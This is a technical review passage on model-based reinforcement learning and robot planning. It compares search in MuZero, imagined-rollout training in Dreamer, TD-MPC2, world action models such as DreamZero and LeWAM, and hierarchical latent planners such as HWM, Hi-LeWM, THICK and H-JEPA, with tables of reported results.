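Most of the benefit of search came during training. By test time, the policy had learned most of what search could find, and further search helped much only in Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum). Deep searches were seldom necessary. Even in Sokoban and Go, looking two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar difference between games. In Go, MuZero performed as well as a search that used the true rules, even with about 100 times as much search time as in training, while in Atari the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations.

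Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points, so prediction errors were not the main limit on test-time search. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to a breadth-first search, which tries every action without guidance from the policy, performance collapsed even with the simulator. They suggest that the value function was inaccurate for actions the policy rarely takes, so overestimated values misled a search that explored them.

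Search also helped little in new situations. Agents trained on up to 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman, scored only very slightly higher on unfamiliar mazes when they searched with the learned model. Searching with the simulator helped more, but scores levelled off well below those of agents trained on the new mazes. This seems to conflict with the results of Sobal and colleagues, whose planner PLDM was the only one of six methods to solve mazes with new layouts. One likely reason is that MuZero's search depends on a policy and value function learned from the training mazes, while PLDM scores its rollouts by their distance to a goal in latent space.

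He, Moerland and colleagues (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent in practice. They cite a proof in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the value-equivalence error, so a low enough loss would guarantee value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on each of Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From each sampled state, they tried every sequence of four or eight actions and compared the predicted rewards with the true ones. The predictions were less accurate for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave inaccurate value estimates for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

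They then removed the policy's influence on the search and replaced the value network with random rollouts. This unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy restored, searching beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than searching with the true dynamics did. In Breakout it did not beat the policy. He et al. conclude that the policy both saves time and keeps the search among actions the model predicts well. This guards against model exploitation but limits the search to small improvements on familiar behaviour.

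### Practising in imagined rollouts

The Dreamer systems, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, take background planning further and do not search when they act. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes their world model as predicting the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues, while also learning to reconstruct the camera image. Training alternates between real and imagined experience.

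1. Start from states in stored experience.
2. Let a policy, the *actor*, choose actions while the world model predicts what follows.
3. Train a value function, the *critic*, on these imagined paths.
4. Make the actor more likely to choose actions that lead to high returns.

The return combines imagined rewards with the critic's estimates. In the most recent version, it is

R_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1}],

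where r_t is the predicted reward, v_t is the critic's estimate, and c_t is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. With λ = 0, the system relies on the critic after a single reward. With λ = 1, it adds up all the imagined rewards and uses the critic only at the end of the rollout. The critic allows the rollouts to stay short, as in Janner and colleagues' system.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. DreamerV3's best-known result came from Minecraft, where a player must gather materials and make a series of tools before mining a diamond. According to the 2023 preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, every DreamerV3 agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human data. Several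 strong competing methods got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. Finding a diamond at some point in training is a much weaker achievement than finding them reliably, and *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally.

DreamerV3 also offers a counterpoint to value equivalence. In tests that blocked different training signals from shaping its latent states, the system relied mostly on image reconstruction, not on reward and value. MuZero shows that a model can support planning without predicting observations, but predicting them can still be the better way to learn useful states.

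Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) learns only from recordings, in three phases. It first learns to predict Minecraft video, then to predict the recorded players' actions and rewards. Finally, it improves its policy on imagined rollouts, with the world model fixed. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without playing the game during training. It also substantially outperformed an offline version of VPT, an earlier Minecraft agent from OpenAI, while using 100 times less data.

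A policy trained in a fixed model can exploit the model's errors, because no real experience is available to correct them. Dreamer 4 limits this risk by penalizing the policy for moving too far from the behaviour it learned from recordings. Its policy update also uses only whether an action did better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a very high predicted return counts no more than one slightly above expectation.

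### Short searches that end in a learned value

TD-MPC2 searches before every action, but only over a short horizon. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, built it from five networks: an encoder, a predictor, a reward model, a value function and a policy. The planner looks for the actions that maximize

Σ_{h=0}^{H−1} γ^h R(z_h, a_h) + γ^H Q(z_H, a_H).

The sum counts the rewards inside the rollout, and Q estimates the rewards after it. Suppose two plans earn no reward within the horizon, but one ends where Q is 0.9 and the other where Q is 0.5. A planner that counted only the imagined rewards would score them equally, whereas TD-MPC2 picks the first. Q serves the same purpose here as the temporal-distance costs that improved planning on TwoRoom.

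TD-MPC2 searches with MPPI, taking some candidates from the policy and the rest from random sampling around the previous plan, so the planner can use the policy's candidates without being limited to them. The training loss combines latent prediction, reward prediction and value prediction, which places TD-MPC2 between a JEPA and MuZero. With the same settings throughout, it outperformed DreamerV3 and a leading model-free method across 104 simulated control tasks. Its advantage was clear on four-legged "dog" robots with 38 action components, where DreamerV3's training was often unstable. These systems all need a reward signal, unlike the latent planners that work from goal images.

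### Robot policies that predict video and actions together

In robotics, some recent policies predict the future without comparing alternatives. A *world action model* generates a short video of what should happen next, together with the actions that would produce it. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built one called DreamZero on a video generator with 14 billion parameters. They describe its task as the product of two predictions:

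P(video, actions | past, instruction) = P(video | past, instruction) × P(actions | video, past).

The first factor predicts a future in which the robot carries out the instruction. The second applies inverse dynamics to the generated frames. A planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC instead proposes actions first and then predicts what each would cause. DreamZero produces one future and follows it, so it doesn't check what a different action would do.

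Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings from a two-armed mobile robot and tested it in new places with new objects. They compared it with vision-language-action models, which output actions without predicting video. Scores are the average progress through each task, with partial credit.

| Tasks | DreamZero | Best pretrained comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of task in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% |
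| 10 new kinds, such as ironing and untying shoelaces | 39.5% | 16.3% |

Progress scores can be much higher than completion rates. In a separate test on a single-arm robot trained with DROID, DreamZero averaged 49 per cent progress on new kinds of task but completed only 22.5 per cent of them. The two comparison models completed 12.5 and 7.5 per cent. The systems also differ in their pretraining, so these results don't isolate the benefit of predicting video.

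Most of DreamZero's failures began with a badly predicted video, which the robot followed. Better prediction should therefore improve this kind of policy directly. Errors don't build up over a whole task, because DreamZero replaces its generated frames with real camera images after each run of actions. Video prediction also lets it learn from recordings without robot action data. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or another robot improved its performance on new tasks by more than 42 per cent in relative terms.

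DreamZero is also faster than the planners described earlier. A basic version took 5.7 seconds to generate each run of actions, but the optimized system takes about 0.15 seconds to generate 1.6 seconds of movement. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds per action. However, V-JEPA 2-AC worked from goal images on different tasks, and Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero only with other policies, so it is still unclear which approach succeeds more often on the same robot and tasks.

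### Refining a policy's proposals with the model

LeWAM combines a world action model with a search. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, train one encoder, a latent predictor and a policy together, with about 17 million parameters in all. The loss is

L = (latent prediction error) + (action error) + 0.04 · SIGReg.

LeWAM's policy learns to turn random noise into recorded actions, much as LeFlow turns noise into paths. It can therefore propose several different ways of reaching a goal instead of their average.

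1. The policy proposes several short runs of actions.
2. The predictor computes where the first five actions of each run would lead.
3. The policy proposes the next actions from each imagined state, and the process repeats until the plans reach the planning horizon.
4. Gradient descent adjusts every plan to bring its imagined end state closer to the goal, with a small penalty for moving far from the policy's proposal.
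5. The system carries out the first five actions of the best plan and starts again.

Compared with LeWorldModel and CEM, LeWAM raised average success from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on tasks with a lot of contact between objects. On four tasks with goals 100 steps away, it raised success from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent. It also planned about 32 times faster. The table shows the results for each of those four tasks. Scene involves a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons, and Puzzle is a grid of linked buttons.

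| Task | LeWAM's policy alone, 25 steps | LeWAM with planning, 25 steps | LeWAM with planning, 100 steps | LeWorldModel with CEM, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 85.3% | 98.7% | 43.3% | 2.7% |
| Cube | 100% | 100% | 82.0% | 4.0% |
| Scene | 88.0% | 93.3% | 56.0% | 36.0% |
| Puzzle | 73.3% | 74.0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Average | 86.7% | 91.5% | 46.2% | 10.9% |

At 25 steps, most of LeWAM's success comes from its policy. Planning adds 13 points on Push-T, but only about 5 on average and almost nothing on Cube or Puzzle. The 100-step trials all began at the start of a recording, so the two distances are not directly comparable, and how much planning contributes at 100 steps remains unclear. On Puzzle, 100-step success is close to zero even with both a policy and a search.

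LeWAM also differs from LeWorldModel in several ways at once. Its policy receives the number of steps remaining to the goal, which a plain latent-distance cost does not use, and joint training changes the world model. When Fu and colleagues removed the policy and planned with CEM alone, LeWAM's predictor scored higher than LeWorldModel's on Cube (86.0 against 63.8 per cent) but lower on Push-T (84.0 against 92.4 per cent).

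LeWAM's real-robot tests used the policy without planning, so the evidence that planning improves LeWAM comes entirely from simulation. On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 33.3 per cent of 90 trials over three tasks, compared with 38.9 per cent for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, and 28.9 per cent for π₀.₅, a much larger vision-language-action model.

Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA independently gave the name LeWAM to a different model. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, they found that a planner that samples raw actions exploits errors in the world model. They got better results by searching over the random noise that their policy turns into actions. The policy could have produced any of the resulting candidate actions, so the search stays near familiar behaviour, as it does with the policy in MuZero.

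*FLEX-WAM* (2026) returns to tree search. One world action model both proposes actions and predicts their results, and each branch of the tree is a 24-frame rollout instead of a single action. The paper shows two long plans that the system found entirely in imagination, so it does not establish that a robot could carry them out.

### When to search and when to practise

Training a policy inside the model suits long tasks with a known reward, especially when the system has to act quickly. In Dreamer 4's Minecraft task, for example, a fresh search before each of 20,000 actions would take a lot of computation. The recordings or the system's own experience need to cover the situations the policy will meet, because training inside the model does little to prevent failures in other situations.

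Searching at each decision is worth the extra computation when goals change often or when the best action depends on details that a policy can't easily learn, as in Go. It works best with a cost or value function that is still valid in the new situation. If the only available value function comes from old tasks, the Minipacman results suggest that even a perfect model will help only a little.

When good demonstrations or a competent policy are available, combining a policy with search in the model is usually the better starting point. The policy proposes plausible actions, and the model corrects them, as in LeWAM, or ranks them, as in the experiments with π₀. It is always worth testing the policy alone as well, because the search may be unnecessary. LeWAM's search helped on Push-T, but on Cube the policy already succeeded in every 25-step trial, so the search only added computation.

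The evidence so far is stronger for world action models when robots must follow spoken or written instructions in unfamiliar places, partly because these models can learn from large amounts of ordinary video. Planners that use goal images are more suitable when a picture can specify the task and the robot has time to compare several actions before it moves.

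## Planning through subgoals at two timescales

Alrasheed and colleagues' short-horizon planner did far better when an expert supplied each next target than when it had only an image of the finished task. A hierarchical planner has to produce these targets, called *subgoals*, itself. Its high level plans far ahead in large steps to choose the subgoals, and its low level searches for basic actions that reach the next one.

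### What splitting a task saves

The earlier example, with three choices at each of 20 steps, had about 3.5 billion possible sequences, which would take four and a half days to check. Suppose the system already has a target state to reach after each of steps 5, 10 and 15. Each five-step part then has 3⁵ = 243 sequences, and the four parts have 4 × 243 = 972 in total. At the same speed, checking them all takes about a tenth of a second.

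Finding the subgoals also adds computation, but if the high level compares ten large moves for each of the four parts, it has only 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations to check. The bigger risk is that it chooses a subgoal the low level can't reach, in which case all 243 sequences for that part fail. Even when every subgoal is reachable, a low level that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on each part completes all four only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

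Subgoals also help when the route first leads away from the goal. In the earlier example of a dot beside a wall, the distance to the goal rose on the way to the door. If the two ends of the doorway are subgoals, the distance to the current target falls with every step. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *H-JEPA* on expert recordings from four simulated environments, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the distance falls at every step. The correlation was between 0.48 and 0.75 for the distance to the final goal, and between 0.89 and 1.00 for the distance to the next subgoal. The subgoals came from the expert's own path, so these figures don't show how easy it is to find good subgoals.

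Placing subgoals at equal intervals along the straight line to the goal doesn't work. For the dot, the midpoint is inside the wall. Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, tested evenly spaced subgoals in latent space on four simulated tasks, and success never exceeded 4.7 per cent. With subgoals from a high-level search, the same low-level planner succeeded in 35 to 72 per cent of trials.

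### Options and Director

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced a general framework for actions that extend over time in 1999. They called such an action an *option* and defined it by the states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. "Walk to the door" could be an option that starts anywhere in a room, takes many small steps, and stops at the door. If a model predicts where each option ends and how much reward it collects on the way, a planner can treat the option as one action.

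Director, a system that Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, learns both levels from camera images. A *manager* policy picks a goal every eight steps, and a *worker* policy chooses basic actions to reach it. The goals are latent states of 1,024 numbers, which would be too many for the manager to set directly. Instead, it picks eight symbols with eight possible values each, and a decoder turns them into a latent goal g. When the worker reaches the latent state s, its reward is

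(g · s) / m², where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s‖.

The reward is 1 when the two states are identical and lower when they differ in direction or length. In the standard version, only the manager receives the task reward and a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Both policies train on imagined rollouts, as in Dreamer.

Director learned to guide a four-legged robot through four mazes in which the only reward came at the goal. A flat Dreamer agent learned only the smallest maze. In a second set of tasks, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order. Director found the order with up to six pads, while Dreamer sometimes succeeded with three. Director's exploration bonus doesn't fully explain the difference, because a flat agent with its own exploration bonus also failed in the larger mazes and with six pads.

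Director's policies are hierarchical, but its world model still predicts one small step at a time, as *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The policies also depend on the reward used in training, so a new task generally requires more training.

### How HWM trains and plans

HWM, the system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, has a world model at each level and needs neither rewards nor policies. The low level uses an existing latent world model with predictor F₁. At the high level, a second predictor, F₂, learns larger jumps in the same latent space.

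1. Take a stretch of a recording and pick N moments in it as *waypoints*. For the robot experiments, N was 3, the stretch lasted up to four seconds, and the middle waypoint fell at a random time.
2. Encode the image at each waypoint k into a latent state z_k.
3. Feed all the basic actions between waypoints k and k + 1 into an *action encoder*, which compresses them into a *macro-action* l_k. On the robot, a macro-action was just four numbers.
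4. Have F₂ predict each next waypoint from the waypoints and macro-actions so far.
5. Adjust F₂ and the action encoder together to reduce the loss

L = 1/(N − 1) · Σ ‖ẑ_{k+1} − z_{k+1}‖₁, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. The macro-actions need no labels, because the loss trains the action encoder to keep whatever helps F₂ predict where the actions lead. The maze experiments use a rollout loss instead.

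Planning then proceeds from the top down.

1. Encode the current image as z and the goal image as g.
2. Search for the H macro-actions with the lowest high-level cost, ‖g − F₂(l₁, …, l_H; z)‖₁, where F₂ gives the final state of the rollout.
3. Use the first state in that rollout, z̃₁ = F₂(l₁; z), as the subgoal.
4. Search for the h basic actions with the lowest low-level cost, ‖z̃₁ − F₁(a₁, …, a_h; z)‖₁.
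5. Carry out the first few actions, observe the result, and plan again at both levels.

The low level receives only the first waypoint. The later ones serve only to ensure that the first is on a path that ends near the goal. As a run continues, the high-level horizon shrinks by one every h low-level steps, down to a fixed minimum. Both levels share a latent space, so the low level can compare its predictions directly with the subgoal. *H-JEPA* and *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) instead give each level its own latent space.

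Macro-actions have no physical units to indicate which values are reasonable, so HWM keeps the last 4,096 from training as a reference. Their means and spreads set the starting distribution for CEM, and the planner clips each component of a macro-action to the middle 96 per cent of its stored values.

On the robot, each level searched two of its own steps ahead and replanned after every action. The two searches together called the predictor 98,000 times per decision, compared with 216,000 times for the flat planner, which searched six steps ahead.

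### Results on a real robot

The flat planner in the robot tests was V-JEPA 2-AC, which has the same architecture and training data as HWM's low level. Both planners received one image of the finished task, along with the arm's position in it. The tests covered ten arrangements of start and goal for the cup and ten for the box, with five trials per arrangement. HWM moved the cup to its goal in 35 of 50 trials and the box in 30 of 50, while the flat planner never succeeded with either. On seven drawer tasks, HWM succeeded in 25 of 35 trials and the flat planner in 10. All 10 of those successes came on two drawers that a simple push or pull could open or close.

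| System | Form of the goal | Cup | Box | Drawers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, flat | Final image | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| HWM | Final image | 70% | 60% | 71% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, flat | Final image and a hand-made subgoal image | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
| Octo | Final image | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π₀-FAST-DROID | Written instruction | 52% | 18% | Not tested |
| π₀.₅-DROID | Written instruction | 68% | 36% | Not tested |

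In the third row, the researchers gave the flat planner an image of the arm at the point of grasping, and its success rose from 0 to 80 per cent on both objects. HWM with the same image also reached 80 per cent. V-JEPA 2-AC could therefore already predict the necessary movements well enough, but its planner couldn't find an intermediate target. HWM found most of these targets by itself.

The comparison with the policies is less direct. The two π models received written instructions and an extra view from a wrist camera. The researchers tried several wordings and eventually marked the destination with a plate, because the models didn't reliably follow instructions with words such as "platform". The π models were also trained on about 77 times as much data as HWM. They have no drawer results because the robot had destroyed the drawer during the Octo trials.

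The 50 trials per object are also closer to ten independent tests than to 50, because repeated trials of the same arrangement usually had the same result. With the cup, at least four out of five trials succeeded in seven of the arrangements, and at most one succeeded in each of the other three. Even so, the difference from the flat planner is clear.

### Longer tasks in simulation

The researchers also added a high level to DINO-WM for Push-T and to PLDM for mazes with layouts that were absent from training.

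| Task | Distance to the goal | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T | 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T | 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| Mazes | 5–8 cells | 100% | 100% |
| Mazes | 9–12 cells | 84% | 95% |
| Mazes | 13–16 cells | 44% | 83% |

The hierarchy helped more as goals got farther away, but the size of the gain on the longest mazes is uncertain. HWM's lead over the flat planner there is either 39 or 20 points, because the paper reports 44 per cent for the flat planner in one place and 63 per cent in a separate comparison of model sizes.

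Model size doesn't explain the improvement. At 75 steps on Push-T, the flat model had a success rate of 17 per cent with 44 million parameters and 15 per cent with 98 million. HWM reached 61 per cent with 94 million.

Part of the explanation is that predicting in larger time steps accumulates less error. On held-out DROID recordings, the low-level model needed up to 16 successive predictions to forecast two seconds ahead, while the high-level model needed one. The low-level model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the high-level model beyond a second and a half.

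Compressing each run of actions into a macro-action also improved planning. When the high level instead searched over the full sequence of basic actions between waypoints, success fell from 95 to 52 per cent on medium mazes and from 83 to 37 per cent on the longest ones. On robot recordings, describing each run of actions by the arm's net movement lowered the cosine similarity between the plan's direction and the expert's from 0.88 to 0.80. This description leaves out the path, so lifting a cup over an obstacle and dragging it into the obstacle can have the same net movement.

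Macro-actions can have too little detail or too much. In the robot experiments, macro-actions with fewer than four numbers often produced invalid plans. With many more than four, the high level proposed subgoals that the low level had trouble reaching. The spacing of waypoints involves a similar choice. On the longest mazes, success was 50 per cent with waypoints 6 steps apart, 78 per cent at 12 steps and 75 per cent at 14.

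### A hierarchy that made planning worse

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added a high level like HWM's to LeWorldModel. They kept its 18 million parameters fixed and trained another 12.5 million for a macro-action encoder and a high-level predictor. The combined model, Hi-LeWM, did worse than the flat planner on Push-T. Success fell from 94.0 to 89.3 per cent for goals 25 steps away, from 52.7 to 38.7 per cent at 50 steps, and from 18.0 to 15.3 per cent at 75 steps.

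To find the cause, they first replaced the high level with an *oracle*, which supplied true future states from the recording as subgoals. At 50 steps, the success rate rose to 73.3 per cent, well above the flat planner's. The frozen low level could therefore follow good subgoals, as V-JEPA 2-AC could on the robot.

Next, they tested the high-level predictor without executing any actions. They had it predict two successive waypoints, using macro-actions from either the recording or CEM, and measured the squared error against the recorded waypoints.

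| Source of the macro-actions | Starting point of the second prediction | Error at first waypoint | Error at second waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | True first waypoint | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| Recording | Predicted first waypoint | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| CEM search | Predicted first waypoint | 0.347 | 0.011 |

With real macro-actions, the predictor was fairly accurate, and its error grew over the second jump as expected. With macro-actions from CEM, the final prediction was almost exactly on target, with an error about 20 times smaller than with the actions that had really led there. But the first waypoint, the only one the low level receives, was more than four times as far off.

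A different first waypoint isn't necessarily a bad one, since there may be several routes to the goal. But other evidence also suggests that these subgoals were poor. When Caselli and colleagues converted them back into images, the block and disk were blurred and poorly placed. The low level also did much better with recorded subgoals.

The problem arises because the high-level predictor, F₂, is trained only on macro-actions that the encoder produced from real movements. CEM can try any list of 32 numbers, including many that correspond to no possible movement. F₂ still predicts an end state for these, and CEM keeps the ones whose predicted end state happens to be near the goal, which is a form of model exploitation.

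HWM's clipping only partly protects against this, because it limits each number separately. Suppose two numbers in a macro-action both range from −1 to 1 in training but are always equal. Clipping would still allow the pair (1, −1), although nothing like it occurred in training. A macro-action with 32 numbers allows more such combinations than the four-number macro-actions HWM uses on the robot. Hi-LeWM's first planner sampled from an unconstrained Gaussian without even this protection, so its failure doesn't directly test HWM's full method.

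### Keeping subgoals realistic

Caselli and colleagues repaired the search without retraining the model. They encoded many real action sequences into a bank of macro-actions and had CEM build each candidate as

l = l_bank + λε,

where l_bank is a random sequence from the bank, ε is a small adjustment and λ sets its size. CEM updates only the adjustments, so every candidate stays near something that happened in training. They also tried *staged execution*, in which the high level plans once at the start and the low level follows its subgoals in order, each for a fixed time.

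| Planner on Push-T | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LeWorldModel | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Hi-LeWM, free search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Hi-LeWM, constrained search with replanning | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Hi-LeWM, constrained search with staged execution | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

The repair beat the flat planner at both longer distances, with a different schedule at each. Staged execution worked better than replanning at 50 steps, perhaps because frequent replanning disrupted a good sequence of subgoals. At 75 steps, replanning worked better because a fixed plan can't correct a bad early prediction.

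The 64.0 per cent result is also fragile. It came from one of eight planner settings, and the next best reached only 48.7 per cent, below the flat planner. Caselli and colleagues reported the best setting for each method, but tried only three settings for the flat planner at this distance. Hi-LeWM's low level also sampled 900 candidates per round, compared with 300 for the flat planner. Part of the 11-point gain may therefore come from more tuning and computation.

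Another way to constrain the search is to allow only a fixed set of macro-actions. With 128 learned codes, success at 75 steps was 34 per cent, while the original continuous version reached 20 per cent in the same comparison. With 16 codes, success was also 20 per cent, probably because so few codes can't represent enough different movements. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* reports the same tendency towards unrealistic jumps in a different design. Its high level turns random noise into possible future states, and its search penalises noise values far outside the usual range.

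Xiang and Liu removed the high-level search. They trained a small network on recordings to take the current state, the goal and the number of steps left, and supply the input that F₂ normally gets from a macro-action. F₂ then produces the subgoal, and the low level searches as before. They tested this on HWM models built on LeWorldModel, and every planner in the comparison searched by gradient descent instead of CEM. FourRoom is a four-room version of TwoRoom with a second, distracting dot.

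| Task | Flat LeWorldModel | HWM with search | HWM with learned subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 26.0% | 51.3% | 70.4% |
| Push-T | 46.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| FourRoom | 40.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| AntMaze | 18.0% | 35.3% | 71.1% |

HWM's ordinary search beat the flat planner on three of the four tasks, so a hierarchy can work well with a small model like LeWorldModel. It added only 2 points on Push-T, where the goals were 74 steps away. But the flat planner reached 46.7 per cent in that test, compared with only 18.0 per cent in Caselli and colleagues' 75-step trials, which used different search methods and test rules. How much a hierarchy appears to help therefore depends heavily on the strength of the flat planner.

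Learned subgoals improved three tasks by 19 to 36 points, so the search for subgoals was a weak point in HWM too. In a smaller test with one trained HWM model, Xiang and Liu also had the network output the subgoal directly, without F₂. Success changed by no more than about 2 points on three tasks, but fell from 70.7 to 59.3 per cent on AntMaze. When the system can learn from recordings which subgoals to choose, a high-level world model may add little on many tasks.

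### Finding the level that failed

A low overall success rate doesn't show which level is at fault. The following tests separate the possible causes.

1. **Run the flat planner at several distances**, with the same low-level model and about the same computation and tuning. If it already succeeds, as LeWorldModel did on Push-T at 25 steps, the task doesn't need a hierarchy.
2. **Give the low level true future states as subgoals.** If it still fails, the problem is in its model, cost or search, or the subgoals are too far apart. Moving them closer together helps to tell these apart. If it succeeds, as in Hi-LeWM's oracle test, the high level needs attention.
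3. **Run the high-level predictor on macro-actions from recordings it hasn't seen.** Large errors at the first waypoint mean that the predictor or action encoder needs better training. If errors are large only at later waypoints, a shorter high-level horizon may be enough.
4. **Repeat the test with macro-actions from the search.** The warning sign is a final state much closer to the goal than real actions produce, together with a first waypoint unlike any recorded state. The search then needs tighter limits, such as a bank of real macro-actions.
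5. **Compare replanning with staged execution.** If the subgoals look realistic but the system still fails, the low level may have too little time to reach each one, or the high level may be changing them too often. Hi-LeWM's best schedule was different at 50 and 75 steps, so this test should use goals as far away as those in the real task.

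## Giving each level of the plan its own representation

In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, HWM plans at two timescales, but both levels share one latent space. A subgoal for a walking robot therefore specifies the position of every leg as well as where to walk. A planner can't predict leg positions far ahead, and it rarely needs them. The alternative is to give each level its own latent space, which requires a rule for what a higher level should keep and discard.

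In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed stacking several JEPAs so that each level keeps what it can predict over its own horizon and drops the rest. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, call this hierarchical JEPA, or H-JEPA, the building block of his design for autonomous machines. In one of LeCun's examples, a driver who knows how the wheel and pedals will move can predict the car's path for a few seconds. Over a longer trip, the path depends on traffic lights and other cars, but the driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive. LeCun also wanted the system to learn its high-level actions, because most earlier hierarchical planners needed people to define them. His proposal contained no experiments, and it left open whether the most predictable features are also the ones a task depends on.

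### Predicting only the important changes

*Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics* (Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues, 2024) introduces THICK, a system whose upper level represents only important changes. THICK adds a short list of numbers, called the *context*, to Dreamer's world model. Each update to the context adds a penalty to the loss, so the model learns to update it rarely. In a game with a locked room, the context changed when the player found the key, picked it up, opened the door and left. In a robot task, it changed when the gripper took hold of a door handle.

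THICK's upper level predicts the situation and action just before the next context change, how many steps away the change is, and the reward collected on the way. Suppose the context changes at steps 7, 12 and 31. The upper level covers the whole run in three predictions. A model that always jumps eight steps needs four predictions, which end at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, whether or not anything important is happening then. THICK's high-level actions are a small set of learned codes for the changes that could come next, such as grasping a ball or pushing it.

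To plan, THICK runs a tree search over these codes and passes the first predicted situation to a low-level CEM search as a subgoal. It chooses a new subgoal only after the context changes. On simulated robot-arm tasks, this planner did about as well as the flat planner PlaNet when the task was short and rewards were frequent, but earned higher returns when the task was long or the reward came only at the goal.

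Gumbsch and colleagues also used THICK to train a Dreamer policy. On the task of stepping on coloured pads in order, they started every system with the same million steps of exploration data. Director then lost its earlier advantage over flat Dreamer, which suggests that the advantage had come from finding the reward rather than from planning towards it.

THICK has to learn from rewards and reconstructed images, and the size of its update penalty determines how finely it divides a task. Zhang and colleagues also point out that THICK's context is just part of a single latent space.

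### How H-JEPA builds its levels

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a working version of LeCun's idea and kept his name for it, H-JEPA. Their version uses neither rewards nor image reconstruction, and each level has its own encoder, predictor and latent space. In the simulated tasks, they built it as follows.

1. Level 1 is LeWorldModel. It encodes an image every five simulator steps into a latent state z_t, and it encodes the five actions in between as a_t.
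2. Level 2 takes every second level-1 state and passes it through a small network: u_t = E₂(z_{2t}).
3. An action encoder compresses the two intervening action codes into a macro-action of four numbers: m_t = A₂(a_{2t}, a_{2t+1}).
4. The level-2 predictor F₂ learns to predict u_{t+1} from u_t and m_t.
5. Levels 3 and 4 repeat the process on the outputs of the level below. One prediction therefore covers 5, 10, 20 or 40 simulator steps, depending on the level.

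For a predictor that reads one state at a time, the loss at level 2 is

L₂ = ‖F₂(u_t, m_t) − u_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(u),

and the other levels have losses of the same form. Training minimizes the sum over all levels. An error at level 3 can therefore change the encoders at levels 1 and 2 as well.

H-JEPA plans from the top down, as HWM does, and replans at every level after ten simulator steps. The top level measures its distance to the goal in its own latent space, and its first predicted state, û₁, becomes the subgoal for the level below. The main difference from HWM is how the lower level compares its predictions with that subgoal. It searches for actions that minimize

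‖E₂(ẑ₂) − û₁‖²,

where ẑ₂ is the state it imagines two of its own steps ahead. The encoder E₂ first converts that state into the upper level's space, so details that the upper level discarded have no effect on the cost. Suppose level 1 encodes a robot's position and the angle of one leg, while level 2 keeps only the position. The subgoal is position 5. One plan ends at position 5 with the leg 4 units from the angle in the subgoal, and another ends at position 3 with the leg exactly right. In a shared space, the plans cost 0² + 4² = 16 and 2² + 0² = 4, so the planner stops short of its target. In level 2's space they cost 0 and 4, and the planner picks the one that arrives.

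### Why slow features survive

H-JEPA learns which features to discard. The encoder and predictor at each level train together, so the encoder can reduce the prediction error by leaving out features that the predictor gets wrong. SIGReg prevents the encoder from discarding all the features.

FourRoom shows how this depends on the horizon. Its second, distracting dot drifts smoothly around the rooms but jumps to a random place about every 35 steps. A level-1 prediction covers 5 steps, so only about one in seven includes a jump. A level-4 prediction covers 40 steps and includes more than one jump on average, which makes the dot's final position nearly unpredictable. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recover each dot's position from the latent states at each level. The distracting dot became harder to recover at higher levels, while the dot the planner controls remained easy. In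 AntMaze, the higher levels likewise lost details of the robot's body but kept its position in the maze. In a typical AntMaze recording, the robot's body movements were about eight times as fast as its change of position.

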